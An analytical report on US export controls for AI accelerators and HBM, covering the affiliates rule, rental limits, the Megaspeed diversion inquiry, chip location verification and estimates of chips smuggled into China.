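A company on the Entity List can set up or buy a subsidiary under another name. BIS has traditionally treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different organisation. A listed parent is a warning sign that the seller should investigate, but the sale can go ahead if the goods are really for the subsidiary.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule, usually called the affiliates rule, that extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed organisations. It counts indirect ownership and adds up the shares of several listed owners. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a buyer and another owned 25 per cent, the buyer would face the same restrictions as its owners. A listed company with 49 per cent would not trigger the rule if it were the only listed owner, so some owners could escape it by selling a few shares.

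The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its 50% Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China. China also extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both suspensions now end at about the same time, and either government could extend its own as part of a deal or let it lapse in a dispute.

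For HBM and accelerators, the suspension makes little difference, because a seller already needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. Joint ventures are the main exception. If a listed Chinese company and a Singaporean one each own half of a buyer, the companies can argue about which is the ultimate parent, whereas the affiliates rule would settle the matter by ownership share.

The rule matters more for ordinary chips, parts and less specialised tools, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without a licence. In December, a supplier of these goods has to decide whether to accept orders that may not ship until after 10 January, when the buyer could be under restriction. The supplier can collect ownership percentages from customers at little expense while the rule is suspended, and can write a right to cancel into the contract for even less.

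### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The licence requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies was in doubt for part of 2026. BIS introduced it for accelerators in November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger rule on worldwide AI exports, moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Some companies then wondered whether the older requirement still applied, or whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

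On Sunday 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it was older than the rule BIS had stopped enforcing. Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

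Bloomberg then reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap. Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the document mostly as a clarification. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls.

BIS has the better argument about what the rule required. The requirement for slightly weaker controlled chips had stayed in its old section, which nobody had suspended. If there had been a gap, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for those chips but not for the most powerful ones, which no regulator would have intended. But BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the rule that contained the relevant words, and it took a year to explain the limits of that promise. A distributor that misread the promise was careless, though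 not obviously dishonest.

The number of chips that went through the loophole is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a guess by one South China Morning Post source. Its headline gives the number as hundreds of thousands of chips, but its text gives hundreds of thousands of servers, which would hold about eight times as many chips. Accounts also differ on how long the doubt lasted. Tech Times counts nearly 18 months from the May 2025 decision, but BIS clarified that decision only a year after it was made. The 18-month figure fits only if counted from the January 2025 rule.

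BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips until further notice, so the guidance did not shut down machines already running. Sellers face more risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the 2023 version applied only if the seller knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent. The current version drops that condition, so BIS can pursue a seller that asked the right questions and got false answers. Careful records may still persuade BIS to reduce a penalty, but they no longer guarantee that the seller has complied.

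### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot buy accelerators can use someone else's over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. For years, a data centre operator in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia accelerators, keep them on site, and rent them all to a company in Beijing. The seller could check the buyer, the address and the freight route, find nothing wrong, and still supply computing power to the restricted market.

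Renting is still generally lawful in small amounts, but BIS put a limit on it on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that accelerators will go to a data centre that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million of total processing performance (TPP). That allows at most 757 H100s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit.

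The rule covers the chips and does not regulate the rental contract itself. If a data centre buys accelerators for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

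A data centre therefore has to vet its customers much as a chip seller vets the data centre, including checking who owns or controls them. The seller also has to ask about those customers. If a Malaysian company orders 5,000 accelerators but its three local clients need only 1,000, the seller should ask who will use the other 4,000.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 accelerators from each of several data centres. BIS counts linked sites together if they share resources and work as a single system, which catches one operator that divides a large cluster between buildings. But unrelated operators may each rent to the same company below the limit, with no way of knowing about the others. Accelerators spread across separate sites are a poor substitute for a single cluster when training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They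 work quite well for answering users' questions, since each conversation can run at whichever site has room.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. Those systems need a lot of computing, and ByteDance and Alibaba have good reason to run them abroad. But the same accelerators can train a language model at night. An operator can see how much power and network capacity a customer uses, but often not what program the customer is running, so it may have to rely on a written promise.

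Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's statements on earlier rentals and the legal position of existing data centres "contestable", which is fair given that BIS had twice said remote access was not an export. An operator that relied on those opinions has a strong defence for the years before the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and the law firm expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects.

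## Checking where the hardware is after delivery

After shipping goods to a vetted customer, a seller has only a delivery address and a signed promise. If the customer later moves the goods, the seller may never find out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that export controls rely on someone detecting diversion through other countries after the sale, but provide no means of doing it.

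Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out accelerators in Malaysia and Indonesia, is the largest known test of that assumption. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023, and that about 86,000 had been counted on site. At six to eight HBM stacks per GPU, the other 50,000 would carry 300,000 to 400,000 stacks.

Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia said it had inspected the data centres several times and accounted for every chip. Megaspeed denies diverting any, and the allegations against it are unproven.

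The gap could have innocent causes. A company may keep servers in a warehouse until its data centre is ready, and a server that moves between two countries may appear twice in their customs data. The number on site is also uncertain. Crypto News Navigator, summarising the same Bloomberg report, says Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell accelerators. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, so the staff could have seen little more than 70,000 accelerators on those visits. The figure of 86,000 must include some other count.

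### Following the paperwork

The cheapest check compares documents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an auditor who picks a random sample of chips and traces each one from the manufacturer to the final building. The licence, purchase order and invoice should name the same parties and quantities. The carrier's tracking data should show the journey, and the buyer's warehouse log the arrival.

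Hardware is hardest to trace when it passes through resellers. A few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world, and an American auditor usually cannot make a foreign reseller show its records. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own because a competent smuggler can forge the papers.

Trade records do reveal careless smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-accelerator server. The total is 0.3 per cent of the value of Megaspeed's imports.

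In Megaspeed's case, customs records showed how many accelerators had arrived. They could not show what happened to them afterwards.

### The visit to Megaspeed

In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described a check on Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

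The statement does not include the results of the visit or the number of accelerators the agents saw. Singaporean officers have no authority in Malaysia or Indonesia, where Megaspeed kept its servers. The agents therefore probably visited the company's offices, where they could question managers but not count the servers.

If the customs data are right, the no-sell listing did not stop deliveries. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwells arrived around November 2025, five months after the listing. The batch may have come from a reseller that already had stock.

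The fate of the inquiry after June 2025 is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Teter emailed them in August 2025 and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to do so. The agents declined to meet. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that officials told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that the department has not said who gave that order.

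Commerce denies restricting its investigators. One of its officials told the Times that Kessler had instructed the agents to handle the case strictly by the book, and the pause followed a request from the Justice Department. Such requests are normal when a criminal case begins, because separate interviews by two agencies can complicate a prosecution. The joint statement promises to correct inaccurate reports but, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes, doesn't identify them.

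Neither account explains why Commerce took no public action against Megaspeed. Commerce could have put the company on the Entity List, or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company voluntarily. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November 2026. Commerce can hardly have held back to keep the inquiry secret, since Megaspeed had known about it for 17 months.

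Nvidia's management has not cleared up the matter either. Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November and was back in the job by the end of the month, gave a closed-door interview to two House committees on 1 December. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Huang said that Teter was responsible for checking customers.

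No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). In December, prosecutors alleged that a new defendant in the Supermicro case had acted partly for Megaspeed.

### Counting the servers

An inspector who counts the hardware at a site needs a list of what should be there, and BIS does not automatically have one. Its licence and export filings record what a buyer has received over the years, but not what is in the building today. Ordinary buyers do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS, but data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

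With a list of serial numbers, inspectors don't need to count everything. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 accelerators were missing, inspectors who asked to see ten by serial number would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent were missing, they would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance. The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves, because a host would choose machines that are still there.

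A sticker with the right number proves little, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly showed. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels. A stronger check uses the secret cryptographic key built into each advanced accelerator. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the signature identifies the chip. This check takes longer and requires the chip to be running.

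Electricity use gives a rough check on the total number of accelerators. If every eight accelerators draw 10 kilowatts, 136,000 would need 170 megawatts before cooling, and 86,000 would need about 108. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it disclosed.

Inspectors can also work remotely by video. An employee carries a camera through the data centre while the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. This saves travel but is easier to fake than a visit in person, particularly now that software can generate convincing video in real time.

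Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS name a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which is too little time to retrieve them from China first. Data centres already replace faulty accelerators, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one American fleet of 1,056, so a few extra removals would cause little disruption. But BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot replicas.

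### Limiting the distance by response time

Location verification uses the same signed reply as the identity check and also times it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds comes from a chip no more than

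*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*

kilometres away.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a query to an accelerator that is supposed to be in Johor, across the Malaysian border, and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The real distance is usually well below the limit, since cables take detours and equipment adds delay.

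| Time for the reply (ms) | Greatest possible distance (km) | Farthest example the reply cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | Johor |
| 4 | 400 | Kuala Lumpur |
| 15 | 1,500 | Bangkok |
| 20 | 2,000 | Southern Hainan, in China |
| 26 | 2,600 | Hong Kong |
| 39 | 3,900 | Shanghai |

The time limit for replies to a landmark in Singapore therefore has to be well under 20 milliseconds. A data centre in Johor with a good fibre connection should meet that easily. It is much harder to meet the limit needed near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the border, so a landmark there would need replies within about 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for the equipment to respond.

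A chip in its declared location sometimes replies slowly, so the verifier has to allow for some delay to avoid false alarms. Smugglers could exploit this allowance by routing a chip's replies from China through a fast private line to Malaysia, and the verifier might mistake the extra travel time for ordinary network delay. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each millisecond of allowance hides about 100 kilometres of such a line. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G phone network, replies from chips in their declared locations varied so much that the allowance came to 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a line from Hong Kong or Shanghai.

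Their own design puts a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package and uses a faster, more regular 5G service. This cuts the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 kilometres. The design has only been simulated, and chip designers would have to build the radio into future products. A data centre's wired connections are probably steadier than an ordinary phone network, so a simpler system may be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

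A chip that doesn't respond to a timing check may have gone to China, or it may be switched off, in transit or in storage. Timing can't locate a chip that is in transit or in storage. But if a registry shows which chips should be responding, the checks can produce a list of the serial numbers that aren't, for inspectors to ask about. Such a list could have shortened the Megaspeed inquiry, which has lasted about two years.

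### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional at first. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the company made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies like Megaspeed that specialise in renting out accelerators. The tool combines server data with communication delays to assess whether a chip is at its authorised location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says that BIS will be able to use the results in audits.

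The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the operator installs the monitoring software and can remove it. Nvidia can reduce that problem by comparing the chips it sold to each neocloud with those that send it data, and treating any that are missing without explanation as a failed check. But Nvidia may not have a complete list of each neocloud's chips, since some buyers get them through server makers and resellers.

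The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). By mid-November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

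According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), facility inspections or company attestations could satisfy the act without location verification. Written attestations alone would add little to the promises that smugglers already make. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which may give owners time to prepare. That is a fair concern, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

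The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already tested a basic version on the H100, so feasibility is a weak objection to rough location checks. The objection is stronger for hardware that would disable a chip in the wrong place, which Ansari thinks would take years to develop.

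Cost is not a strong objection either. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper figure is about the price of 45 AI servers.

Privacy depends on how much data the system collects. A timed reply needs only the chip's identity and the time, but data from the server can reveal how heavily customers use the server. Foreign governments may object to either. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. A compulsory location check would give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases, though it was already holding back H200s without such a check.

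Disabling a chip after a failed check would make mistakes more harmful. In the system that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. They would pause a chip that fails a check until it passes one, and flag it only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine. But failures may not be independent, because a network fault could delay replies from thousands of chips at once.

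### Why HBM is harder to check

These location checks do not work on an HBM stack itself, because it has no network connection or secret key and works only when a processor sends it commands. Makers store a serial number and a manufacturing date in each stack, but someone has to connect the stack to suitable equipment to read them. A copied number would look the same as the original.

Stacks are also easy to hide. At HBM3E's dimensions, 10,000 of them contain less than a litre of silicon, would fit in a few boxes with their trays, and use no electricity in storage. They would be worth $40 million at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted. The same amount would buy about 150 eight-accelerator servers, which would fill a room and need about 1.5 megawatts to run.

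Once a packager has joined a memory stack to an accelerator, checks on the accelerator also cover the memory. If a workshop later removes the memory, the accelerator stops responding. But the decoy chips that smugglers reportedly use have simple processors with no need for a secret key, and the Chip Security Act might not cover these decoys. If the final text defines its chips by the export code 3A090, the act could in principle apply to loose stacks, because the code includes HBM. The Commerce Department would then have to choose a mechanism that works for a part that cannot communicate, which in practice means inspections and records.

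Inspectors get most of their information about HBM stacks before delivery to the final user, from the memory maker's shipment records and the packager's counts. After delivery, evidence comes mainly from taking Chinese accelerators apart. A stack's serial number can then be traced to the first buyer, months or years after the stack left Korea.

### Staff, money and penalties

BIS has to carry out these checks alongside its work on every other controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The administration requested $303 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year, 60 per cent above a budget of about $190 million, and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would still leave a shortfall, and they suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to share the work. Auditors paid by the exporters they check would have a conflict of interest, so BIS would need to repeat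 some audits itself.

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in the mid-2020s, and in 2025 reportedly just one for Southeast Asia and Australia. It completed more than 1,000 end-use checks in a typical recent year, with help from agents who travelled from the United States. That total covers every kind of controlled good and doesn't show how many checks involved accelerators, how many serial numbers inspectors read or how often they found something missing.

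According to the joint statement of 16 November, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This figure counts only charges and does not measure how much hardware officials recovered. It may reflect where investigators looked more than how much smuggling there was.

The same statement says export penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be more than $5 billion, so the departments probably weren't comparing total penalties. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Neither case involved HBM or smuggled accelerators, so rising penalties don't by themselves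 show that officials are finding more diverted hardware.

Seagate and Cadence could afford their fines, but a reseller set up to move a few hundred servers can close down, and its owners may be in a country that won't extradite them.

### Cooperation by transit countries

American officials generally need the host government's consent to inspect a data centre abroad. In Megaspeed's case at least three governments each had part of the information.

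Singaporean police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, according to Evertiq. They suspected false declarations in purchases of servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The police also looked into whether the servers had then left Malaysia. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The outcome of her case does not establish where the servers went.

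Malaysia is better placed to find out. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had set up a task force with the digital minister (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. This gives customs officers a legal basis to stop a server at the port, but they can use it only if they know the box contains one. Malaysia also wants to attract data centres, and frequent inspections could deter investment.

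Taiwan can act earlier, because its companies make and package so many of the chips. Its prosecutors have brought their own case over Nvidia servers, and since June 2025 Taiwanese companies have needed a permit to supply Huawei or SMIC. A smuggler can still avoid the permit requirement by using an unlisted front company.

South Korea could help most with memory. Samsung and SK Hynix may face extra compliance requirements if American scrutiny of Nvidia grows, according to *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers* (Jo, 2026), although Washington had announced none by 9 November. Korean customs already records the exporter, destination and quantity of each shipment. If it shared those records with customs officers in Taiwan and Malaysia, they could look for small packagers that imported too many memory stacks for the number of finished accelerators they declared.

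## Estimating how much gets through

Inspections and indictments reveal individual diversions, so any total has to include an estimate of undetected smuggling. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and a third of China's.

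Estimates here are in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. One B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half H100s, so the number of chips can differ a lot from the number of H100-equivalents.

### Counting the known cases

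Epoch AI started with a list of twelve alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. The other ten total about 30,000, and the smallest involves a student with six chips.

Nine-tenths of the count therefore comes from two cases in which it is uncertain how much reached China. The count includes all the Megaspeed chips that were not counted on site and all of the suspicious buyer's Supermicro servers, though prosecutors have tied only about a fifth of those servers to particular shipments.

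Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of estimates. Each run uses a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion for the Supermicro servers that reached China, and between zero and 50,000 for Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI applies a further discount, typically 20 per cent, for false or exaggerated reports.

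### How the detection rate drives the result

The total also has to include schemes that nobody found. For this the study divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled capacity that has come to light:

total = alleged capacity × share that really arrived ÷ detection rate.

Nobody has measured the rate at which authorities detect smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Its 90 per cent range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

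The table shows how the total, in H100-equivalents, changes with different rates. The calculation is simplified and is not Epoch AI's own. The first column of totals counts every allegation in full. The second uses the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges and applies the 20 per cent discount, which reduces the count to 153,000. The third is the same except that it counts no diversion by Megaspeed.

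| Detection rate | All allegations true | After discounts | After discounts, without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25 per cent | 1.1 million | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 33 per cent | 850,000 | 460,000 | 330,000 |
| 60 per cent | 470,000 | 260,000 | 180,000 |
| 80 per cent | 350,000 | 190,000 | 140,000 |

The simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this half of the study, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone produces nearly the same range in the discounted column. Better evidence about Supermicro or Megaspeed would narrow the estimate somewhat, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

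A detection rate of 25 per cent could be too low, because large schemes are harder to hide and make up most of the known volume. If investigators have found most of the large schemes, they have found well over a quarter of the capacity. The rate could be too high for recent shipments, since cases take time to surface. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges about a year after the shipments they had traced, so a list drawn up in April 2026 probably misses much of what was shipped in late 2025.

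Later cases offer a rough test of the detection rate. EarthMade, the California reseller whose owner prosecutors charged in October, is not on the April list. Its alleged $300 million of servers would hold about 8,500 accelerators. If investigators had already found 80 per cent of the smuggled capacity, only about 38,000 H100-equivalents would have remained undetected, and EarthMade would account for roughly a fifth of them. If they had found 25 per cent, about 460,000 would have remained, and a case of this size would be unremarkable. A few more cases like it would make the highest detection rates hard to defend.

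Random checks would give a better estimate. Tax authorities can audit randomly chosen returns to see how much evasion their ordinary methods miss. BIS could similarly check randomly chosen serial numbers if it had a registry to draw them from.

### Counting the sellers

The other half of the study starts inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and sellers advertise. Its estimate is the number of sellers times the number of chips each handles in a year, plus an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

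Epoch AI bases its estimate of the number of sellers on press investigations. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors claiming to have the chips, but spoke to only 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops making the same claim and spoke to only 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It estimates that each handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and allows for larger sellers while the H20 was under restriction in 2025. It assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers.

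For 2024, the geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 118,000 chips, or 144,000 after the allowance for direct imports. At the low ends of the ranges, 38 sellers with 204 chips each would have moved fewer than 8,000. At the high ends, 150 sellers with 12,000 each would have moved 1.8 million. The simulation avoids most of this spread because it varies each seller's volume separately, so high and low volumes partly cancel out.

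The estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It may be too high because brokers often sell to other brokers, so several may report the same chips, and some may advertise stock they don't have. It may also be too low if some sellers avoid reporters.

### What the blend adds

Every smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a Chinese user, so the diversion and resale sides estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI averages them and gives more weight to the diversion side, which has better evidence. Despite this weighting, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000.

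This comes from averaging lopsided distributions. Suppose two estimates each have an equal chance of being 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so each has a median of 500,000. The averages of the nine possible pairs have a median of 600,000. The blend also has a narrower range, because an extreme average requires both estimates to be low or both to be high.

Averaging the two estimates in this way is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But they share some sources, and five cases appear on both lists, so if one newspaper exaggerated, both estimates could be too high. A more cautious method would treat each estimate as a possible answer and draw sometimes from one and sometimes from the other. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would be about as wide as the original ranges.

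The evidence reasonably supports an estimate of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, possibly more than a million. The 660,000 figure is too uncertain for its second digit to mean much.

### The 2025 estimate from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The report models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, place large orders with server makers, and send part of the hardware to China.

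| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The two chip counts for 2024 differ by about a quarter, and the H100-equivalents by more than half. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled that year were H100s or H200s, while the earlier model assumed about 67 per cent and more of the older A100s. Epoch AI also assumes more Blackwells for 2025 than ChinaTalk did.

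The three chip estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The resale half of the 2026 study uses CNAS's method and several of its ranges, and ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on CNAS's 2024 figure. All three rely on much the same press reports.

CNAS also gathered separate evidence from three Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers said how much stock they had, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Even accurate listings would show stock on one date, while the model estimates a year's imports.

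### When two countries' trade records disagree

Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on journalists uncovering smuggling. China's customs service records imports from Malaysia, and Malaysia's records exports to China. Mirror analysis compares the two records, which should roughly match.

Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries do not match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $280,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,400 servers holding 91,000 chips. That is about a fifth of the chips in the April estimate, which is plausible for one of several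 routes.

Smuggling could easily produce this pattern. Lying to Malaysian customs helps a smuggler avoid export controls, but Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of the chips, so the importer has less to hide. In October Malaysia stopped $12.2 million of servers that the shipper had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the servers had gone on to China, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components, while China might have recorded an import of servers. About 260 shipments of that size, or eleven a month for two years, would produce the whole gap.

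There are also innocent explanations:

- China generally records imports by the country that made the goods, while an exporter often records the next destination. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could count as a Malaysian import in China and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't.
- Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through its ports or free-trade zones.
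- The two customs services may put the same machine under different product codes, or record it in different years.

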